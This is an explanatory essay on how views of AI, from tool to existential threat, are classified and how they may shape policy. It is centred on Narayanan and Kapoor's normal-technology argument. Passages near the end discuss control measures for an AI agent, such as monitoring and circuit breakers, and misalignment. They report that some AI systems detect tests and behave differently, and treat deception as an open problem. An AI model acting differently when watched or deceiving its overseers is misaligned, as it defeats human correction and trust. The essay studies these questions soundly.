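# How People View AI's Significance, from Tool to Existential Threat, and How Those Views Shape Policy

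## What does it mean to see AI as a tool, a revolution or an existential threat?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people otherwise do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing programs or recognising faces. Engineers build most current systems by machine learning, in which an algorithm uses very large amounts of data to adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well. They write few rules by hand. The people who make, study and regulate these systems disagree about how much they matter. Some see AI as useful software, while others compare it with electricity, expect it to abolish poverty and disease, or fear that it will end human life.

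Legislators who expect AI to be useful software would presumably write different laws from legislators who expect it to cause human extinction. Writers on AI often state as fact that views of the technology shape policy. Testing that claim first requires clear terms for the different views.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most mental tasks, though definitions vary widely. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) gives a demanding definition of "strong AGI" that two teams with opposed forecasts agreed on: systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every mental task. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them.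 An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A loss of control could be small and brief, such as a trading program that its owners cannot switch off for an hour. Existential risks also include threats unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid.

### Five views of one system

Suppose a city welfare office installs an AI agent, a system that carries out a task with many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. The agent reads applications for housing benefit, writes to applicants about missing documents, and decides the simple cases by itself.

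Someone with the **Tool view** sees AI as one more product that people use, like the spreadsheets caseworkers already had. If it makes a mistake, the office is responsible under the rules that already cover its mistakes. In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025) defends a version of this view against two rivals, which see AI as a competitor or a collaborator. Margaryan argues that machines are not agents because they lack forethought and intention, so the person should stay "at the helm".

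On the **Normal-technology view**, the agent will eventually matter a great deal, but first the office has to rewrite its procedures, retrain staff and decide who hears appeals, and every other office in the country has to do the same. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, named this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use the phrase to describe AI now, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its large effects to take decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.

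Holders of the **Acceleration view** would say the office took too long, because applicants went without money while it hesitated. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, makes the same argument about lives in a manifesto on the firm's website. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), he says that slowing AI down will cause preventable deaths, which he calls a form of murder. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), he wants the free market to decide AI's future.

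People who hold the **Catastrophic-risk view** worry about future agents more than about housing benefit as such, because companies are making these systems more capable and independent while nobody understands their inner workings well enough to predict what a far stronger one would do. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has worked on this problem for two decades, concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. It wants governments to halt development.

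Finally, a critic with the **Present-harms view** asks whom the agent turns away. It may repeat past prejudices if it was trained on the office's earlier decisions, and the applicants had no say in installing it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) as its example of this position. DAIR's researchers want communities to help decide what gets built and to be free to refuse a harmful system even when it works. People who hold this view think talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harm AI is already causing.

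### Four questions inside one spectrum

Seeing AI as a tool, a revolution or an existential threat involves four separate questions: how large the change will be, how fast it will come, whether it will be good or bad, and whether humans will stay in control. Published typologies sort these views into a few types in various ways, but most people meet them arranged on a single line, with "tool" at the calm end and "threat" at the other, which combines the four questions into one. Typical answers to the four questions look like this.

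| View | How large? | How fast? | Good or bad? | Do humans stay in control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Modest | At the pace of other software | Depends on the user | Yes, as with any product |
| Normal-technology | Like electricity or the internet | Over decades | Mixed, with familiar costs such as inequality | Yes, by ordinary means |
| Acceleration | Enormous | Fast, if governments allow it | Overwhelmingly good | Yes; AI adds to human power |
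| Catastrophic-risk | Larger than any earlier technology | Possibly very fast once AI does AI research | Disastrous by default | Not without strict limits |
| Present-harms | Already serious for those it hurts | Now | Bad for people with little power | Companies and states do; the public does not |

No column puts the rows in order from tool to threat. Accelerationists and people who fear catastrophe give much the same answers on size and speed but disagree completely on the rest. The Present-harms row has no natural place in that order.

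People disagree less about how big AI's impact will be than these labels suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the Asterisk essay with the team behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. They agreed that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, but disagreed about what comes after that, since the *AI 2027* team expects AI to become more important than any previous technology. In a later clarification, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that their position seems sceptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble.

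Disagreements about speed can concern either how quickly AI improves or how quickly its effects reach the rest of society. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a group it calls "the alarmed", who expect capabilities to keep improving, perhaps faster, as companies buy more computing power, improve their training algorithms and connect AI systems to more tools. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that. They forecast slow change because of the later steps, in which methods become working products and those products change habits, organisations and laws. A striking new model is therefore weak evidence against their forecast, and a disappointing one is weak evidence for it, as they point out. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects may come gradually at first but denies that this shows what kind of technology AI is. That objection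 seems right as far as it goes, because a slow change can still have unprecedented results.

Whether the change is good or bad depends partly on which people one considers. Andreessen expects everyone to benefit from growth eventually, while MIRI's researchers expect everyone to lose. In DAIR's view, the same system can serve the agency that buys it and harm the people it assesses, so a verdict on AI overall leaves out the main point, which is who benefits and who is harmed.

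People also disagree about control, and here the word "tool" is ambiguous. It can mean that AI is minor, or that AI does only what people use it for. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool in the second sense and reject the first. Helen Toner, in a 2025 talk, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, treats the second sense as a reasonable starting point because it fits most technologies and has fitted most AI. If it stays true, the main concern is who uses AI and for what. Toner then gives reasons to doubt that it will. Developers train these systems rather than assembling them from parts they understand, some systems detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and companies have a strong financial incentive to make them general and autonomous. Toner also suggests a middle possibility, that advanced AI might resemble a market or a bureaucracy, which has no mind but which people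 cannot simply put down after use.

*Keep The Future Human* proposes a standard for how much control over an AI system is enough. People must be closely involved in what the system does and make the key decisions. Where it acts alone, its makers must guarantee limits on its actions, giving the probability that the limits will hold and a reason to believe that figure. The welfare agent, which settles simple cases by itself, would need such a guarantee.

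Narayanan and Kapoor might object to separating the four questions. They describe their position and its rival as worldviews, closely connected sets of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, and warn that people who mix the two risk contradicting themselves. Some answers are indeed connected, since anyone who expects superintelligence soon has more reason to worry about control. But the same guide says that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Someone may well think, for example, that AI will spread slowly and still escape control.

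### Frames, beliefs and preferences

Much of the research on views and policy studies what people say rather than what they believe, using the idea of a frame. The classic account is political scientist Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), which defines framing an issue as selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a certain definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Two councillors can frame the same welfare agent differently without either saying anything false. One presents it as a way to clear the backlog, where the problem is late payments, the cause is understaffing and the remedy is more automation. The other presents it as a discrimination case, where the cause is old prejudice in the data and the remedy is an audit or a ban.

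Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the certain option, only 22 per cent chose it. This is a narrow form of framing, in which the descriptions are equivalent. Most political framing changes which facts people hear about at all, and de Vreese and Lecheler acknowledge in *Framing Theory* that scholars have no agreed definition that covers every use. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any reader.

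A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that AI could escape human control within ten years. A frame is a way of presenting an issue, which a speaker can choose for effect. A senator who privately fears extinction, for example, may talk in public about jobs because voters care about them. A policy preference is a policy a person wants, such as a licensing law.

People with incompatible beliefs about AI can support the same policies. The two Asterisk teams disagree sharply about superintelligence, but both want AI companies to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to test the systems, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. The LessWrong critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is *not* a normal technology. It is therefore risky to infer officials' beliefs about AI from the laws they support,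 or the laws they support from their beliefs.

People can also interpret a frame in ways that don't match the beliefs behind it. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell expected "AI as normal technology" to become a catchphrase among policy people that was open to misinterpretation. The phrase did mislead some readers. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that they expect any powerful technology to have unforeseen social effects. A lobbyist could quote the title to argue for doing nothing, which Narayanan and Kapoor never recommended.

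### From belief to law

Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues, and not others, gain policymakers' attention. Legislators have limited time and staff, so they never consider most of the problems that somebody thinks are urgent. Framing affects what people think an issue is about, and rival framings can compete for legislators' limited time. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe a perceived conflict of this kind between "AI Ethics", concerned with immediate harms, and "AI Safety", concerned with the future risks of powerful systems. In CSET's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground or Be Swept Aside*, Toner and Zachary Arnold warned that while the two camps attack each other, large technology companies and investors are preparing to oppose practical controls of any kind.

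The claim that views about AI shape policy assumes several steps. People hold a belief about AI and express it in a frame, the frame gets policymakers' attention, that attention leads to a proposal that fits the frame, and the proposal becomes law. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

To show that officials' beliefs produce their frames, a researcher has to compare what they think in private with what they say in public, since speeches alone don't show whether the two differ. The best evidence that frames affect attention is an experiment that gives different messages to randomly chosen groups of officials. Without one, records over time can at least show whether the talk came before the attention, though an outside event, such as the launch of a popular chatbot, can increase both at once.

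Attention may lead only to hearings, or to a bill with a very different remedy from the one the frame promoted. Entman describes how a frame can keep attention within narrow limits. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or try sanctions first. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait lay outside that frame, so journalists did not treat it as news and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. At the last step, from proposal to law, votes, lobbying, budgets or courts can stop a bill, whatever its sponsors believe about AI.

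Policy can also shape how a government describes AI. A government that has already decided to subsidise its AI companies has good reason to describe AI as a race between nations, so its documents would show the frame and the policy in agreement even though the frame did not lead to the policy.

Much writing on the subject skips these steps. Margaryan asserts that the way people talk about AI influences how they regulate it, but offers no test. Oldenburg and Papyshev go further, using the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, a vision of a desirable future through technology that a group shares and institutions act on. Because the definition includes institutional action, applying the label assumes part of what needs proving. They read one manifesto-like text for each of three groups (MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR) and found that all three present the future as largely fixed unless the group's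 own remedy prevails. They then traced similar assumptions in the AI policies of several governments. The manifestos may have influenced the policies, but the similarity could also arise if both drew on the same older ideas about technology, or if officials picked up the language after making their decisions. Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and leave the question to future interviews with the people involved.

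## Which typologies of views on AI exist, and what do they sort by?

To trace how a view of AI shapes a law, a researcher first has to decide who holds which view. Writers have proposed many typologies for this, but these group the same person with different people because they sort by different things. Some sort the people who argue about AI. Others sort possible futures or kinds of technology, so readers have to work out which category a given person would choose.

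### Camps and factions

Oldenburg and Papyshev separate MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR by how each assesses risk, which they consider the most direct way to tell narratives about AI risk apart. They then ask four sets of questions about each group's text: what society will look like; who wins and loses, and which values matter; whether AI continues earlier technical progress or breaks with it; and whether people can still change its course. On winners and losers, for example, MIRI's researchers expect whoever controls a superintelligence to gain power briefly before all of humanity loses. Andreessen expects entrepreneurs to do best and markets to spread the benefits. DAIR's researchers want community members to help design research and be paid for it.

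Oldenburg and Papyshev chose prominent organisations that publish documents resembling manifestos. They used Andreessen, an individual, to represent accelerationists because accelerationists have few formal organisations. Oldenburg and Papyshev call the result a snapshot and leave a full taxonomy to later work, but this understates the problem with relying on one text per group, because the three texts are different kinds of writing. MIRI's *The Problem* argues about what superintelligence would do, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* aims to rally supporters, and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* sets out how an institute should treat its collaborators. If DAIR's researchers wrote little there about where AI is heading, that may be because the document is about something else.

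Using a single text to represent a group also hides disagreement within it. In their review of earlier work, Oldenburg and Papyshev describe critical scholars as suggesting that governance is futile and, in the next sentence, as favouring regulation and having informed the EU's AI Act. Presumably different scholars hold these positions, but nobody could tell that from one institute's research principles. Oldenburg and Papyshev's finding that all three groups treat the future as largely fixed has a similar weakness. People write manifestos to make readers act, so they usually warn of what will happen otherwise, and such warnings, like flood warnings, are not necessarily fatalistic.

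The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders sort people in the AI debate by motive. Their essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on the website Schneier on Security, divides them into doomsayers, reformers and warriors, and treats vocabulary as a clue to a person's faction. Doomsayers, such as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, talk about safety. Reformers talk about ethics or integrity. They include Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after criticising ever-larger language models and later founded DAIR. Warriors talk about national security and competition with China.

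Schneier and Sanders openly side with the reformers. Their warriors are a mixed group. Some have genuine security fears and others, as the essay points out, simply want money. Sam Altman of OpenAI asks for regulation that his company can afford, while investors in smaller companies fight regulation. The label may help readers ask who profits from an argument, but it is a poor guide to which laws a particular warrior wants.

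Margaryan sorts views of AI into competitor, collaborator and tool according to who has agency, meaning forethought and intention, which Margaryan denies that machines have. In the competitor framing, agency passes from people to machines. In the collaborator framing the two share it, and in the tool framing people keep it. Fear of unemployment and fear of superintelligence therefore both fall under the competitor framing, although a union that wants money for retraining and a researcher who wants to halt AI development may have little else in common.

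In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) sort views by whether AI is expected to transform society at all, a question they regard as logically prior to whether it will be good or bad. "Transformationalists" think AGI is coming and will transform society, while "sceptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. This puts people who expect AI to save humanity in the same group as people who expect it to kill everyone.

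Both camps have strong and weak members, depending on how much certainty they claim. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, is a strong transformationalist because he calls this humanity's destiny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak one because he thinks superintelligence is likely but not guaranteed. Weak sceptics, such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, make their own long-range forecasts and get less dramatic results. Strong sceptics think such forecasts are impossible or not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini place near this end, looked no more than ten years ahead.

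Fisher and Severini trace the split to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation speeds up. For the third, they compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up further progress. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate, progress is steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and growth becomes self-reinforcing, as transformationalists expect.

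They conclude that these questions may never be fully answerable, which seems too strong. In one of their own examples, Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to data from the early 2000s and predicted that internet use would level off at about 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent. Forecasts about AI that include dates can be checked in the same way.

### Futures and kinds of technology

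*Five Worlds of AI* (Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, 2023) sorts possible outcomes of AI into five scenarios. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI disappoints people, as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, but people still use it as a tool and mostly benefit. AI-Dystopia has much the same technology, but governments and companies use it for surveillance, and a tiny elite grows rich while others lose their jobs. In the last two scenarios, AI improves itself without human help. It looks after people in Singularia and wipes them out, through hostility or indifference, in Paperclipalypse.

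Aaronson and Barak, both theoretical computer scientists, then consider what regulation would be for in each world. In AI-Fizzle, regulation hardly matters. In Futurama, they want rules that stop a few companies or governments from monopolising AI, and perhaps trials before mass release, as for medicines. In Singularia, regulation would be unnecessary. In Paperclipalypse, perhaps only a worldwide shutdown backed by military force would help. No other scheme here connects beliefs to policy so explicitly, but Aaronson and Barak are reasoning about what each belief implies and have no data on which policies its holders support.

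In *Five Worlds of AI*, Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak also admit that some people could call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia, so their categories depend partly on the observer's judgement. A reader commenting on the piece on the forum LessWrong objected that each category covers many possible worlds, and that representing each with one vivid example makes the categories look further apart than they are.

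Nate Silver, the statistician and election forecaster, sorts technologies only by the size of their effect. His 2024 book *On the Edge*, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, quotes at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, borrows the logarithmic scale for earthquakes. Each step up is ten times as powerful and about a tenth as common. Post-it notes score 6, credit cards a low 7, electricity and the internet 8, and fire and the printing press 9. A 10 begins a new epoch, as AI would if it took over humanity's dominant position. Someone who rates AI a 10 therefore expects it to have a hundred times the effect expected by someone who rates it an 8.

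Silver considers separately whether the effects would be good. Mowshowitz, who expects a 10 to end badly, says most of the better arguments for a good outcome are arguments that AI will never reach 10. If so, many disagreements between optimists and pessimists are about how large AI's effects will be. The scores are matters of opinion, though. Silver put the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s, but when Mowshowitz polled readers on whether it mattered more than various 6s, it lost badly.

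In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies how societies govern AI, describes three perspectives on AI itself. From the superintelligence perspective, the main concern is one or a few systems vastly more capable than people. From the ecology perspective, the main concern is a world full of different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. From the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even mundane versions could shift wealth and military power.

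A person's perspective affects where they look for risk. Someone worried about superintelligence concentrates on the few groups likely to build it. The other two perspectives draw attention to what Dafoe calls structural risks, such as the climate change and urban sprawl that followed the combustion engine. No single person intended those effects or could have prevented them. Dafoe thinks people should use all three perspectives. In a 2022 handbook chapter, also called *AI Governance*, Dafoe offers three lenses that nest inside each other: AI as a general-purpose technology, as an information technology and as an intelligence technology. Someone who fears superintelligence could then accept the comparison with electricity but consider it incomplete.

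### Four positions in seven schemes

The table places MIRI, Andreessen, DAIR, and Narayanan and Kapoor in each scheme. Oldenburg and Papyshev placed the first three in their own scheme, and Schneier and Sanders named Gebru as a reformer. The other entries are inferences from the schemes' definitions and what each person or group has published, and some are debatable.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR | Narayanan and Kapoor |
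|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Assessment of risk | Existential risk | Accelerationism | Critical AI | No place |
| Schneier and Sanders | Vocabulary and motive | Doomsayer | Warrior, loosely | Reformer | No clear place |
| Margaryan | Who has agency | Competitor | Collaborator or tool | Tool | Tool |
| Fisher and Severini | Whether AGI will transform society | Transformationalist | Transformationalist | Sceptic, if anything | Weak sceptic |
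| Aaronson and Barak | Outcome | Paperclipalypse | Futurama or Singularia | AI-Dystopia | Futurama |
| Silver, quoted by Mowshowitz | Size of impact | 10 | 8 or more | No score | About 8 |
| Dafoe (2020) | Kind of technology | Superintelligence | General-purpose technology | General-purpose technology | General-purpose technology |

MIRI and Andreessen want opposite laws, but both belong to Fisher and Severini's transformationalist camp. Andreessen, DAIR, and Narayanan and Kapoor all fit Dafoe's general-purpose perspective, although Andreessen rejects most regulation and DAIR wants communities to be free to refuse a system. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the Normal-technology view, have no obvious place in either of the first two schemes, which were designed to identify groups that warn about AI or call for faster development.

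If a minister calls AI the most important technology in history, a researcher using Fisher and Severini's scheme would group the speech with both MIRI and Andreessen, and could not tell whether to expect a ban or a subsidy. A researcher using Oldenburg and Papyshev's scheme could not classify the speech unless the minister also mentioned risk. A study's finding that a government is "influenced by existential-risk narratives" may therefore depend partly on the scheme used.

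### Why present-harms critics fit badly on one line

DAIR's researchers fit in two places on a scale from "AI matters little" to "AI may kill everyone". They reject talk of superintelligence, which puts them near Narayanan and Kapoor, but they also think some systems should not be built, which puts them near MIRI. The scale sorts people by how large they expect AI's effects to be, whereas DAIR's researchers mainly ask who has power over AI.

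Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, has drawn the debate both as a straight spectrum and as a horseshoe. The horseshoe brings the two ends close together, so it can show that people with opposite forecasts sometimes want similar restrictions. But it still places everyone on one line, and people close together on it may disagree about a specific bill. A ban on superintelligence, for example, would do nothing about an AI agent that wrongly rejects welfare applicants, the kind of system DAIR thinks needs attention first.

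*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) offers some evidence that a single scale from optimism to pessimism suits some subjects better than others. The study used several language models together to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the reasoning behind each, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions by different speakers and had the models judge whether one person could hold both. The models found a contradiction in 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs about existential risk, but in only 37 per cent of the pairs about jobs and 26 per cent of those about AI's effects on human relationships. Someone can believe, for example, both that AI will make a country richer and that it will put many of its clerks out of work.

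The kind of disagreement also varied by topic. On existential risk, speakers mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. On relationships, speakers disagreed more about values and definitions. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda's report that AI companions reduced measured loneliness, but he questions whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as what people were missing. The podcast's guests tend to argue about science and technology, so they probably include few critics like DAIR's researchers, and the results may understate how often people disagree about values.

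Even the line between the critics and their supposed opponents varies. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" camps differ over what counts as knowledge but share some concerns. Alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values, sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of either. Dafoe thinks that presenting the two approaches as being in conflict is unhelpful and often wrong, because different risks call for much of the same research and policy.

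### Metaphors that classify AI

People also sort AI informally whenever they compare it to something. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 such analogies under five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and its side effects. He also lists the policy concerns that come with each one. Calling AI a tool raises questions of reliability and engineering. Calling it "the new electricity" highlights its spread across industries and its effect on inequality, while "god-like AI" suggests a force beyond human control. Calling chatbots "stochastic parrots", meaning that they imitate language without understanding it, draws attention to bias and fundamental limits.

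These match the views in the table fairly well, but a metaphor is weaker evidence of someone's view than it looks. A comparison with nuclear weapons can present AI as a strategic asset that a state must acquire before its rivals. Fisher and Severini recount that UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the same comparison for the opposite purpose in 2023, citing developers' warnings of an existential threat while proposing global governance. Maas notes that calling an AI system a black box stresses that nobody can see how it works, but can also hide the human decisions that went into it.

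The choice of comparison can matter directly in law, because judges often reason by analogy from things the law already covers. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different implications for their legality. Maas also describes a case where a state rejected a metaphor. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as bourgeois pseudoscience. Philosophers turned against comparing people with machines, and the dominant view became that computers were "tools to think with" rather than thinking machines. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Maas presents this as a metaphor holding back a field, but the campaigns were part of a wider anti-American drive, so politics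 may have decided both which metaphor scientists could use and which research they could do.

Lists of metaphors, like lists of camps, vary from researcher to researcher. Stone (2026) complains in *Narrative Frames* that researchers often invent a new typology for each study, usually without a transparent method, which makes their results hard to compare. Stone instead groups 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a general database, by theme and checks them against 82 earlier studies of metaphor, producing 49 frames for use in any political debate. This makes comparison easier, but someone still has to decide which frame a phrase belongs to.

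Such lists also go out of date, so a scheme based on one year's speeches may misclassify the next year's. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, built a taxonomy of AI metaphors in August 2024 with the help of the chatbot Claude. Most of the metaphors then emphasised wonder and usefulness. Little more than a year later, she reported in Making Science Public (2025) that the metaphors had shifted.

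### Categories from texts and groups from surveys

Nearly all these schemes come from reading. An author decides which differences matter, names the categories and finds people who exemplify them. This is a good way to clarify positions, because people who write manifestos have usually thought about how their ideas fit together. It doesn't show how many people hold each position, or whether anyone outside the debate combines ideas in the same way. Aaronson and Barak say they describe extreme cases, and real opinions may be mixtures.

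Survey researchers work in the other direction, starting with people's answers and looking for groups who answer similarly. One statistical method, latent class analysis, assumes that each respondent belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that each group has its own probability of answering yes to each question. A computer estimates the size of each group and its probabilities by finding the values that best reproduce the actual answers. One group might turn out to expect enormous change, welcome it and still want strict regulation, a combination that matches none of the published camps.

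The groups can only reflect the questions in the survey. If none concerns who should be able to refuse an AI system, people who agree with DAIR will not form a separate group and will probably be counted among the general pessimists. The researchers also decide how many groups to look for and what to call them, and a name such as "doomers" can suggest much more than the answers support.

Koçak and colleagues combine features of both approaches by studying recorded speech but counting conclusions across many speakers instead of choosing one text to represent a camp. Two human coders checked the extracted reasoning for thirty speakers. Even so, 76 per cent of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to supply. The premises speakers most often left unstated were value judgements, which an author needs to sort people by what they want from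 AI.

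## Why do some people see AI as a tool or a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor state nearly all of their premises, while most people who argue about AI leave some unstated. This makes the normal-technology view easier to examine than its rivals. Their argument begins with how technologies spread, moves to what gives a technology power and how people keep control of it, and ends with policy.

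### Four stages, each with a speed limit

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the route from a laboratory result to a changed economy into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new habits, kinds of organisation and laws. The legal scholar who reviewed the paper for Jotwell gave an example from legal work. Building the next language model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

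Narayanan and Kapoor think something slows each stage. Invention slows because AI researchers crowd around popular ideas. For decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems. This limit matters least to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which they say would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

The outside world limits how fast AI can improve. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat every human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on a road can kill someone. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry or even each firm. As a result, AI cannot yet do dependably everything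 it is capable of doing. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors urge developers to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind.

This step depends on whether AGI can come out of an "ivory tower", a question raised in *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the assumptions behind slow timelines. If AI companies can make their systems competent at most jobs without leaving the laboratory, this speed limit mostly disappears.

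Narayanan and Kapoor have more data on adoption and diffusion. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to understand, so testers miss problems. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

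Even where safety matters less, people change their routines slowly. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an assisted hour produced about a quarter more than an unassisted one. Someone who opens a chatbot twice a week can easily hold the Tool view and see AI as a handy product, whatever its makers expect of it.

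Their main historical comparison is electrification, as the economic historian Paul David described it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and hiring and training them differently. Nobody could work out the best arrangement in advance, so industries had to experiment.

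The economist Paul Krugman calls this a good example because it helped economists predict the delayed payoff from information technology, but he thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. No radical new technology drove the great productivity boom after the Second World War, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early. The computer boom is a reason not to assume from David's history that the payoff will last once it arrives.

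### Power instead of intelligence

The four stages might delay a dangerous AI without making it safer, so Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument for human control. They set aside "intelligence", which they think nobody can measure on a single scale, especially across species, and focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare an AI system with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent.

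They admit exceptions such as chess, where a person working with a computer can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. But they expect few real tasks to be like chess, and they think trained people should keep up with AI at forecasting political events such as elections and at persuading people to act against their own interests.

People who fear superintelligence expect AI systems to gain power as they become more capable, until humans lose control of them. They doubt that anyone can prevent AI from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, hoping that a very powerful AI would still act as people wish. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to keep capable systems from gaining much power.

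Engineers already have many methods for this. With the welfare agent that decides simple housing benefit claims, auditors could test it on old cases before the office installs it, and again every few months. Monitoring software could alert a manager if refusals suddenly rose. A circuit breaker could stop the agent when errors passed a set limit, and a fail-safe could then send every new claim to a caseworker. Under the security principle of least privilege, the agent would be able to open only the files it needed. The office could make the agent's decisions reversible, have it refer uncertain cases to a caseworker, and use a simpler, more dependable program to monitor it. Formal verification could prove mathematically that critical parts of the code met their specification.

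This list includes having a person approve every decision only as an extreme. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the person would end up approving decisions without scrutiny, or that the organization would lose out to a less careful competitor. They predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

They also expect companies that control their AI poorly to do worse in the market. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and is ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures. They give social media as a counterexample. When a car crashes, people know whom to blame, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms have done to society, so companies had less reason to be careful and regulators were slow to act.

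Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest on misalignment, in which an AI pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. They argue that a system that takes orders too literally would never get near important decisions, because if a robot sent out to buy paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off. This argument works for clumsy systems, but less well for a system that behaves properly while people are testing it. Toner, among others, has pointed out that some systems can tell when they are being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that AI also helps people detect it and that developers can examine a model's internals. They may be right, but only if detection improves at least as fast as deception, and the history of electricity cannot settle whether it will.

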